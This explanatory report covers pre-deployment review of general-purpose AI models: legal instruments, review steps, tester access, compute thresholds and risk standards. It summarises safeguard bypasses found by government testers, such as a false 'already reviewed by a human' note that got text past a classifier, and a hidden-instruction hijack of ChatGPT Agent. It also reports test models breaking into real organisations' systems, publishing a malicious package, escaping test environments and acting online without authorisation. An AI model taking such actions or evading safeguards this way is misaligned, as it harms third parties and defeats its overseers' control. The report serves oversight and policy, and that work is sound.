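# Pre-deployment review and guidance for general-purpose AI models

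## What is pre-deployment review of a general-purpose AI model?

In a pre-deployment review, someone other than the developer examines an AI model before the developer releases it. The examiner can be a government institute, a private testing company or a university group. In Britain and the United States, examiners have mostly had no say over the release. They report their test results to the developer, who decides what to do.

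In autumn 2024, for example, the AI company Anthropic let the US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes test an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it to the public. The testers assessed the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. The model solved 32.5% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, got past its safeguards in most cases. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release on October 22, 2024, and called them preliminary because the testing was done with limited time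 and resources.

The British institute is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then was officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026 (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

### Models, release, review and guidance

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by training on data until the model does something useful. Under the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), a model is general-purpose if it shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Large language models such as Claude are the usual example. The Act uses a separate term, "system", for a product built on a model. A chatbot, for example, is a system,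 and the model is the part that generates its replies. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given time, and most proposals for review concern only frontier models.

Release means making a model available outside its developer. The developer may give it to a few selected organisations, sell access to anyone who pays, or publish the weights for download. The closest term in EU law is "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the Union for the first time. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, this can include offering a product that uses the model through an API, an interface through which other companies' software sends the model requests. The looser term "deployment" usually means release to outsiders in the phrase "pre-deployment review", but a developer can deploy a model among its own staff long before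 that.

Developers also test their own models, but those tests are not review. For the June 2024 release of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic tested the model for weapons knowledge, hacking and autonomous work against thresholds it had set itself. Only UK AISI's separate test of a near-final version, recorded in Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, was a review.

Guidance is advice, or a published standard, on what to do before release. A developer may lawfully ignore it unless another rule makes it binding, but a legal duty can depend on guidance that is only advice. For example, President Biden's executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) directed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. The order also required developers of the largest models to report how those models performed in tests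 based on the guidelines. Until the guidelines existed, developers had to report any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a few other dangers.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

1. Published guidance: a body tells all developers what to do before release, and any of them may ignore it.
2. Individual advice: a body tells one developer what it thinks of one model, and the developer decides.
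3. Notification: the developer must tell an authority that a model exists or is on its way.
4. Mandatory disclosure: the developer must hand over information, such as test results or security measures.
5. Access for testing: outsiders run the model themselves and need not rely on the developer's account of it.
6. A waiting period: the developer holds the release back for a fixed time, then may go ahead whatever the reviewer thinks.
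7. Conditional clearance: an authority lets a release proceed on stated conditions, such as extra safeguards or a limit on who gets access.
8. A licence: release is unlawful until an authority grants permission, which it can later take away.
9. A power to stop or recall: an authority can block a particular release, or order a model that is already out withdrawn.

The items in the lower half of the list already exist in some form. The UK AI Safety Institute gives individual advice. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) described the institute as "not a regulator", said that it did not aim to call any system "safe", and disclaimed responsibility for companies' release decisions. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to notify the European Commission. President Biden's order made disclosure mandatory. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June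 2026, provides for access up to 30 days before a model goes to other selected partners, but only if the developer agrees (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

An important difference among the kinds of review listed above is whether the developer may refuse. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release, although the two had worked together before. Even a routine requirement to submit a form binds an unwilling company, while a testing agreement binds it only as long as it wants to take part.

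The order of the top two is also debatable. Under a licence, the developer has to show that its model meets the standard, and it can't release the model until the authority approves. Under a stop power alone, the developer can release the model unless the authority makes the case for stopping it. But a government can use a stop power on a model that people are already using, and it doesn't need a licensing system to do so. The United States does not license AI models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that in 2026 the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

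*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 contributors from AI companies, universities, think tanks and a law firm, offers a coarser scale based on forms of enforcement. The mildest is voluntary certification. A supervisory authority that punishes developers after they break a rule is stricter, and a licence, which developers must get before they act, is stricter still. The contributors thought voluntary schemes alone would probably not be enough for frontier models, and that a licence was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate.

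### Why a general-purpose model is hard to review as a product

Product rules usually start from what the product is for. EU law does this for AI systems through their "intended purpose", which covers the use, context and conditions that the provider sets out in its instructions and sales material. A reviewer can then ask whether the system serves that purpose safely. A general-purpose model has no such specific purpose, and whether a use is harmful can depend on context that nobody can see while building the model. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of copywriting, which is useful to a company writing internal messages and harmful in the hands of a propagandist. A reviewer also cannot test every use, because there are far too many possible tasks.

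The product also keeps changing after it goes on sale. Customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and connect it to search engines and other software. They also find better ways to prompt it, such as telling it to reason step by step, which users found improved its answers. In the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice questions about biology research tasks. When the American institute gave it bioinformatics software, it did better and at times beat the experts, though its weights had not changed. So a reviewer has to decide which tools to give the model and guess which ones will exist a year later.

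A model may change so much after review that it is unclear whether it is still the same model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidance, as CMS explains it, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. UK AISI has considered retesting models after significant changes, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

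A model may also have dangerous abilities that nobody knows about. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to skills that had appeared quite suddenly as language models grew, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they acknowledged that researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. They also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that a developer must "deploy it to a million people" before discovering some of what a model can do. If he is right, a review before release comes too early for the most informative test, which is wide use, and this limits what anyone should expect from a single check. That seems a better argument for releasing a model in steps and reviewing it again at each one than for skipping the review before release.

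By the time an outsider sees the model, the developer may already be using it. Anderljung and colleagues noted that companies often run a model internally and with paid testers before a wide release, that some models may never be intended for release, and that thieves can steal a model before or after launch. A rule that takes effect at release comes too late for internal use, paid testing and earlier theft. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The wording leaves unclear whether this exception covers a model that already does everyday work for its developer.

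### From training to open weights

A model can pass through five stages, though not every model goes through all of them. Many never reach the last.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What a review at this stage can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The team building it | Whether and how training goes ahead, and how well the developer guards the weights; there is little to test yet |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff | The rules for internal use, protection against theft, and whether outsiders get the model at all |
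| Partner access | Selected organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure | Which partners get it, and which safeguards the developer adds before a wider release |
| General access | Anyone with an account | Safeguards and account checks; the developer can still switch the service off |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Later versions only; nobody can call back the copies |

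The first two stages come before release, and partner access is already a narrow release. The government tests of 2024 came late in this sequence, when models were nearly finished and close to launch. Executive Order 14409 puts its voluntary check a step earlier, before partner access. Biden's order applied as early as training, since it required companies to report even planned training runs. An early review can still influence how a developer secures and uses a model internally, but the reviewer sees an unfinished model. A late review examines nearly what the public will get, but the developer then has the most reason to want a quick answer.

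Partner access can last a while. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of a model called Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software (NHPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). A developer can cut off partners who use a model through its servers, but not partners who have received the weights. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, against the terms of the licence. It is therefore better for a review to treat giving partners the weights as close to open release.

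### History, 2023 to 2026

The AI Now Institute dates proposals for an "FDA for AI", named after the US drug regulator, to 2017. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that he would create an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". Jason Matheny, who ran the think tank RAND, also called for licensing. The paper *Frontier AI Regulation* came out in July, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley later included licensing in a legislative framework, which *Certified Safe* (2024) describes. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson objected that licensing was a recipe for "technological stagnation", and Congress did not enact it.

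President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required developers to report their training plans, security measures and red-team results to the federal government if they used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, nine AI companies agreed to let governments test their models before and after release. The British institute had started testing by February 2024, according to *Third progress report* by its chair, Hogarth (2024). That June, Hersey (2024) still called Anthropic's decision to share a model "a rare move" in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*. The American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

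The US government returned to pre-deployment testing in 2026. In May, a month after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Executive Order 14409 followed in June. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, Carvao (2026) found the case for such testing defensible but the process much less so, because the Trump administration had spent most of the previous year dismantling Biden's version.

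## What would a review involve, step by step?

A review starts when the developer tells a reviewer that a model is coming, and can continue long after the model is released to the public. The ten steps below mostly follow what UK AISI, CAISI and the companies they work with have published about their testing. Research on access for outside testers fills in some of the gaps.

### Steps 1 and 2: notice, then an agreement on scope and secrecy

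The developer first tells the reviewer roughly when the model will be ready, what it expects the model to be good at, and when it plans to release it, so that the reviewer can prepare. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that staff design the tests, have them checked and write a draft report before the model arrives. The draft already contains the scoring rules and the kinds of headline claims to expect, which leaves less to do during the limited time for testing.

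In the United States, the government must also decide at this point whether the model is a covered frontier model, because only that label triggers the request for access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes adding independent assessors but concedes that they would take extra time.

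Political pressure can also discourage developers from giving reviewers notice of a new model. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Next, the developer and the reviewer agree on which risks the reviewer will test for, what access it gets, how long it has, and what it may publish. The developer needs to protect its unreleased product, and the reviewer needs to protect its test questions, which a developer could use to train the model to pass. The UK AI Safety Institute kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent this kind of manipulation, and it planned to publish only some of its results. It also wanted "non-logging" guarantees, which are promises that the developer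 won't record the reviewer's queries.

The main protection for the developer is limiting who sees what. UK AISI gives each main company and each pre-release test its own code name, and only people on a named list can see the material they need. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests measures that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which file, and reading rooms on the developer's premises. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

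Giving outsiders access to a model still carries some risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists seven dangers: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that stays open after the work ends. A reviewer who works with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

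### Step 3: access

Researchers usually sort access into three levels. With black-box access, the reviewer sends the model requests and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view. But they draw the lines differently. Charnock and colleagues count a version without refusal training as black-box access and fine-tuning as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, puts both in a separate "outside-the-box" category with documents, source code and logs. An agreement is therefore safer if it lists exactly what the reviewer will get.

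| What the developer provides | What a reviewer can establish | Limits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What a user can get from the model, and whether known jailbreaks work | A refusal can hide an ability, and nobody can try more than a tiny share of possible prompts |
| A "helpful-only" version, without the training to refuse harmful requests | How much dangerous help the model could give if its safeguards failed | A dishonest tester could misuse it |
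| Visible reasoning, the working the model writes before it answers | Whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance | The written reasoning may not match what produced the answer |
| Fine-tuning | What the model could do after a customer or thief trained it further | The training data and methods would help an attacker if they leaked |
| Probabilities of possible next words | How likely a particular answer is, without sampling thousands of replies | A tester could work out parts of the model's design |
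| Weights and full internal workings | Hidden abilities and behaviour that prompts miss | The greatest risk of theft |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether the developer's claims match its own results | The developer may choose what to show |

In the AI Security Institute's experience, testers need a helpful-only version of the model, a way to switch safeguards off, and the ability to fine-tune in order to test well. Developers often provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Fine-tuning matters most for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train it further.

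A reviewer can be allowed to study a model's weights and run any process on the model without being able to copy the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access. Access this deep is still rare, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving reviewers more access when more is at stake. Ordinary queries might be enough for a minor update, while a big jump in capability calls for partial access to the model's internals. They suggest full access in some cases, including when the decision to release depends on the results. If they are right, a government with the power to stop a release would need full access, which reviewers now seldom get.

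### Steps 4 and 5: testing the model's abilities, then its safeguards

Capability tests ask what the model could do at its most dangerous, so the reviewer prefers a version with few or no safeguards. UK AISI's early plan had three tiers:

- Light testing is automated. The model answers sets of questions, which another AI model grades using experts' marking guides, and tries tasks such as breaking into a practice computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting.
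- Standard testing follows if the light tests suggest a jump over earlier models in a worrying area. For one to two weeks, staff adapt prompts and tools to the model by hand, invent new attacks and bring in some experts.
- Elevated testing is for large jumps or alarming results, and can take several weeks. It can include a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

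At every tier, staff tune their prompts on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because using the same tasks for both would exaggerate its abilities. The institute called the tiers a work in progress. It did not yet know how often a light test would miss something a deeper one would catch.

The tests can also do damage. In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment at Irregular, an outside firm, had left them connected. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment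 Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that a Meta model also got out of its test environment through a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular.

UK AISI also had an accident when Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access for a test, took a series of unauthorised actions online. In response to these incidents, Anthropic paused all outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, then restarted them under new conditions, set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers must by default use a sealed environment and check it before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, state the limits in every prompt, and monitor each run live so that they can end it. These conditions seem sensible for any reviewer, though they leave less time for testing.

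Safeguard testers check whether someone could get dangerous help from the product in the form users will get. In 2025 UK AISI spent months attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, before and after the company released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what UK AISI received, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also turned off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

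Anthropic gave testers versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Testers also saw the scores from the classifiers, which are filters that look for harmful requests and replies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers found they could get text past a classifier by adding a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it.

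Inside help like this makes flaws quicker to find, but real attackers don't have it, so the reviewer must judge separately how likely an outsider is to succeed. OpenAI reports that by the end of its work with UK AISI, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. UK AISI's short post, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that the work needed in-depth access but gives no results.

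### Step 6: the developer's own evidence

A reviewer can't repeat every test the developer has done, so it also examines the developer's records. The developer may hand over test reports, transcripts, descriptions of its safeguards and details of the training data. UK AISI also wanted regular discussions, before and during testing, with the staff who knew the model best.

The evidence a developer gives a reviewer can be very limited. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave METR, an independent testing organisation, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Full reports and transcripts are much more useful. A reviewer can use them to discover that a model scored badly because the test was poor, or that the developer reported only results with the safeguards switched on. Knowing how much of the training data covered dual-use subjects, which have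 both peaceful and harmful uses, also helps the reviewer decide where to look. But a developer may leave out unflattering results, and a reviewer with only a summary will struggle to notice.

### Steps 7 to 9: a draft finding, fixes and advice

The reviewer adds its results to the draft report and shows it to the developer, which can correct errors and ask for cuts. Some cuts are reasonable, such as the details of a working attack. For developers' own reports, Charnock and colleagues suggest removing only sensitive details that aren't central to the results, and the same limit would suit the reviewer's report. The reviewer should also state in its finding which version it tested, with what access and for how long, because finding no dangerous ability after a week of ordinary queries is much weaker evidence than finding none after a month with fine-tuning.

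The developer then fixes what it can, and the reviewer attacks the model again. A narrow fix may stop one attack but not similar ones. When government testers used encoded text to get harmful exchanges past Anthropic's filters, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. A repair of that size just before launch would leave little time for retesting.

In Britain and the United States, a review results in advice, and the developer decides whether to follow it. Under Executive Order 14409, the US testing scheme cannot be read as authorizing a compulsory licence. The public may still take "tested by the government" to mean "safe", but UK AISI thought the science was too new for a test to certify that a model is safe.

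### Step 10: follow-up after release

After release, the developer should keep the reviewer's access open and report significant changes. According to UK AISI, a retest could be justified if, for example, the developer adds a tool such as web search or lets customers fine-tune the model, or if outsiders discover new ways to improve its performance.

Testing again after release can uncover serious problems. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and attacked it again after its release in July 2025. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the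 flaws within one business day.

Follow-up is harder if the developer withdraws the old version, because nobody can repeat the original tests on it. Charnock and colleagues want outsiders to keep access to a model even after a newer one replaces it.

### A worked timetable

Suppose a developer plans to give selected partners access to a model on day 30 and release it to the public on day 60. One possible rule gives reviewers access 30 days before partners, the longest period that Executive Order 14409's voluntary scheme provides for. Another requires that reviewers get access 45 days before "release".

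| Rule | Review starts | Time before partners get the model | Time before the public gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before partner access | Day 0 | 30 days | 60 days |
| 45 days before release, meaning public release | Day 15 | 15 days | 45 days |
| 45 days before release, meaning partner access | Day −15 | 45 days | 75 days |

If "release" means public release, review under the 45-day rule would start 15 days later than under the 30-day rule, despite its longer review period. Partners would get the model when the reviewer was only a third of the way through. A developer could also give the model to a large group it calls partners before any review. If "release" includes partner access, the 45-day review would start 30 days earlier than if only public release counted, when the model may not be finished. This broader definition can also delay access for hospitals or banks that want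 to use the model to find weaknesses in their own security.

If UK AISI's light and standard tiers of testing take two weeks each and run one after the other, a review that starts on day 0 finishes both on day 28. That leaves two days for fixes before partner access, and no time for elevated testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is also about 28 calendar days. Reviewers have often had far less time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

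Suppose the developer retrains the model on day 20. Under the 30-day rule, the reviewer has ten days left, and its results so far are for a model that nobody will release. Restarting the 30 days would give the reviewer enough time to test the new model, but it would move partner access from day 30 to day 50 and penalize a developer that retrained the model to fix a problem the reviewer had found. If the 30 days don't restart, a developer could submit a weak early version and replace it with a stronger one near the end.

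As a compromise, the reviewer could repeat the automated tests on the new version, which takes a few days, and extend the review only if the results change much. If the developer has changed only a filter outside the model, the reviewer could repeat just the safeguard tests. The AI Security Institute has considered saving time another way, by doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembles the final one. It had not settled how close the proxy must be, or how to check that the results still held for the model the public would get.

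## Which models would be reviewed, and what standard would they have to meet?

A review scheme needs a trigger, which determines which models reviewers examine, and a standard, which determines whether a model is fit for release. Existing laws mostly set the trigger as a number that a developer can calculate in advance, but they are much vaguer about the standard. For example, a model might give some help with cyberattacks, have safeguards that usually hold, and have taken 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Whether anyone reviews it, and whether it passes, depends on the trigger and standard lawmakers choose.

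### Training compute

The most common trigger for review is training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. For a language model, a usual estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer knows roughly what the figure will be before training starts and can't lower it by making the model act less capable than it is.

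Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which put it in the Act's systemic-risk class. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at more than 10²⁶ operations.

The imagined model's training compute is four times the European threshold but less than half the Californian one. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission, but could argue under Article 52 that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. In California it would not be a frontier model, however good it was at hacking. California's count also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs), so another 7 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would take the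 model over the threshold.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations already looks too high to capture the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on Twitter that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under SB 53 if one of its models exceeded the threshold, but its models below the threshold would not count as frontier models.

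"Most" allows for exceptions, and in the same discussion Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models did use more, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0, and that training methods introduced in 2026 get about three times as much out of each operation. If he is right, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with about 10²⁶ operations. Another gain of the same size would lower that to about 3 × 10²⁵, less than the imagined model used. The discussion's opening post called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon need only small ones.

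Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that also used the 10²⁶ threshold. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the larger ones the bill covered.

Lowering the compute threshold creates a different problem. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. The investor David Sacks objected that this would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. His objection is reasonable because computing is getting cheaper, so each year more companies will be able to afford 10²⁵ operations. But training methods are also improving, so the models that can be built below any fixed threshold become more dangerous each year. No single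 threshold solves both problems. A low threshold would work better as a trigger for a short form and some quick tests, with the results determining which models get a full review.

### Capability, revenue, users and the developer's own judgement

A capability trigger is closer to what people worry about. The US voluntary scheme uses a classified threshold for cyber capability, which the imagined model might exceed despite its modest size. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether it needs review, and good tests are running short. The testing organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

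Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has even steps. One more degree on a thermometer is always the same amount of extra heat, but ten more points on a benchmark may be a small improvement in one part of the scale and a huge one in another. This is a serious problem for a trigger that depends on the size of the jump from one model to the next. It matters less for a trigger based on whether a model can complete a particular task, such as taking over a defended computer network without human help.

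Revenue is easy to check, and SB 53 uses it alongside compute. The law classes a frontier developer as "large", with heavier duties, if the developer and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A revenue floor partly meets Sacks's objection, because it spares small companies paperwork they can't afford. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up can spend billions of investors' money on training before it sells anything, and a laboratory that gives away its weights may never earn much from them. It therefore seems reasonable to excuse companies below a revenue floor from reports, but not from safety tests of very capable models.

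The number of users matters because a flaw in a popular model can hurt more people. The European Commission can put a model in the systemic-risk class even if it falls below 10²⁵ operations. Reach is one of the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. A model is presumed to have a high market impact if it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A new model has no users before release, so this criterion can trigger a review in advance only when the model will replace an already popular model or go into an already popular product.

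Finally, lawmakers can let developers choose which of their models to submit. Developers know their models best and know about them first, but they have an obvious reason to leave out problematic ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's SB 53 as a compromise in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state report recommended in November 2026 that the state set baseline standards instead of the companies, and that independent testing continue through training,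 development and deployment.

### When an updated model counts as new

Developers update models so often that a review restarted in full after every change would never finish. But if updates never triggered a new review, the scheme would soon rely on tests of a model that nobody uses any more.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidance, a model remains the same model whatever its original developer does to it after the main training run. If another company modifies it, the result counts as a new model, as a rule of thumb, when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the imagined model, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 1047 would have used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, together with a minimum cost of $10 million, for fine-tuned versions of the models it covered.

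Neither number has much to do with safety. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals with a tiny fraction of that compute, which makes the model far more useful to a criminal. Instead of using a number, SB 53 requires disclosures for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides what is substantial.

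Small updates can also add up. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its upgrade (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same score on the text-prediction test that measures initial training. On Anthropic's index of overall capability, they scored 130, 133 and 140, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's post. Suppose a rule required a new review after an eight-point rise. If reviewers compared each version only with the previous one, neither update would trigger a review, even though the total rise was ten points. Reviewers should therefore compare each update with the last version they reviewed.

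It would be sensible to treat a model as new when any of these things happens:

- The developer runs a new main training run, or continues the old one for long enough to change the results of quick automated tests.
- A test in a dangerous area, such as hacking, improves by more than its normal variation since the last review.
- The developer removes or replaces a main safeguard.
- The model gets tools or permissions that let it do things it couldn't do before.
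- The developer publishes weights that it previously kept on its own servers.

Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic keep training the same underlying model and release versions of it along the way. If so, there is no obvious point where one model ends and the next begins. That possibility is a good reason to rely mostly on test results.

### Six standards and one model

Suppose 200 criminal groups attempt a serious cyberattack each year. With the AI tools already on the market, 14% succeed. With the imagined model and no safeguards, 20% would. The safeguards keep out 90% of the groups, which go back to their old tools. The other 20 groups use the model and carry out four successful attacks. Without the model, they would have carried out 2.8, so it adds 1.2 attacks a year. An average attack does $5 million of damage, and one in 1,000 is a catastrophe that does more than $1 billion.

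| Standard | Rule in this example | Result for the imagined model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk limit | The yearly chance of a catastrophe carried out with the model's help must be at most 0.2% | 4 attacks × 1/1,000 = 0.4% | Fail |
| Added risk | The model must add at most 0.2% to the yearly chance of a catastrophe | 1.2 attacks × 1/1,000 = 0.12% | Pass |
| Capability limit with safeguards | If the model without safeguards raises the success rate by 5 points or more, safeguards must keep out 95% of attackers | A rise of 6 points; safeguards keep out 90% | Fail until the safeguards improve |
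| Reasonable care | The developer must take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents | Extra monitoring costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm | Pass only with the monitoring |
| Benefit against risk | Expected benefits must exceed expected added harm | $15 million of benefit; $6 million of harm | Pass |
| Safety case | The developer must make a convincing argument that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use | Convincing for known partners, weak for the public | Depends on the use |

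An absolute limit has to specify both how severe a harm must be and how likely it may be. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block only models that threaten over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). SB 53 uses almost the same figures to define catastrophic risk. Setting the likelihood is much harder, because billion-dollar attacks carried out with an AI model's help are rare and nobody has good statistics on them. An absolute limit has the advantage that a developer can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

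An added-risk standard allows that excuse, and there is some sense in it, because blocking a model does little good if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. The standard is also easier to test. Reviewers can run a human uplift study. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. But the comparison gets easier to pass with every release. If ten developers each add 0.12% to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, all ten pass, yet together they add about 1.2%, six times what the standard allows for one. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, would prevent this.

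Developers' own safety frameworks mostly pair capability limits with safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. A reviewer can then test the capability and the safeguards separately, without guessing how many criminal groups there are. The choice of 95% still depends on such a guess, though. Safeguards that strong would also bring the imagined model down to the absolute limit of 0.2% if there were 200 criminal groups, but not if there were 400.

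Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law that SB 1047 would have applied to AI developers. Congress is considering a federal duty of care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula: a party is careless if it skips a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. In the example, the extra monitoring costs $1 million and would halve the number of groups that get through, preventing 0.6 added attacks and $3 million in losses, so the developer should pay for it. If identity checks on every customer cost $20 million and prevented the other 0.6 attacks, the developer could leave them out. The standard adapts well to new techniques. However, courts usually apply it after somebody is hurt, when they can see what went wrong, while a reviewer would have to apply it before.

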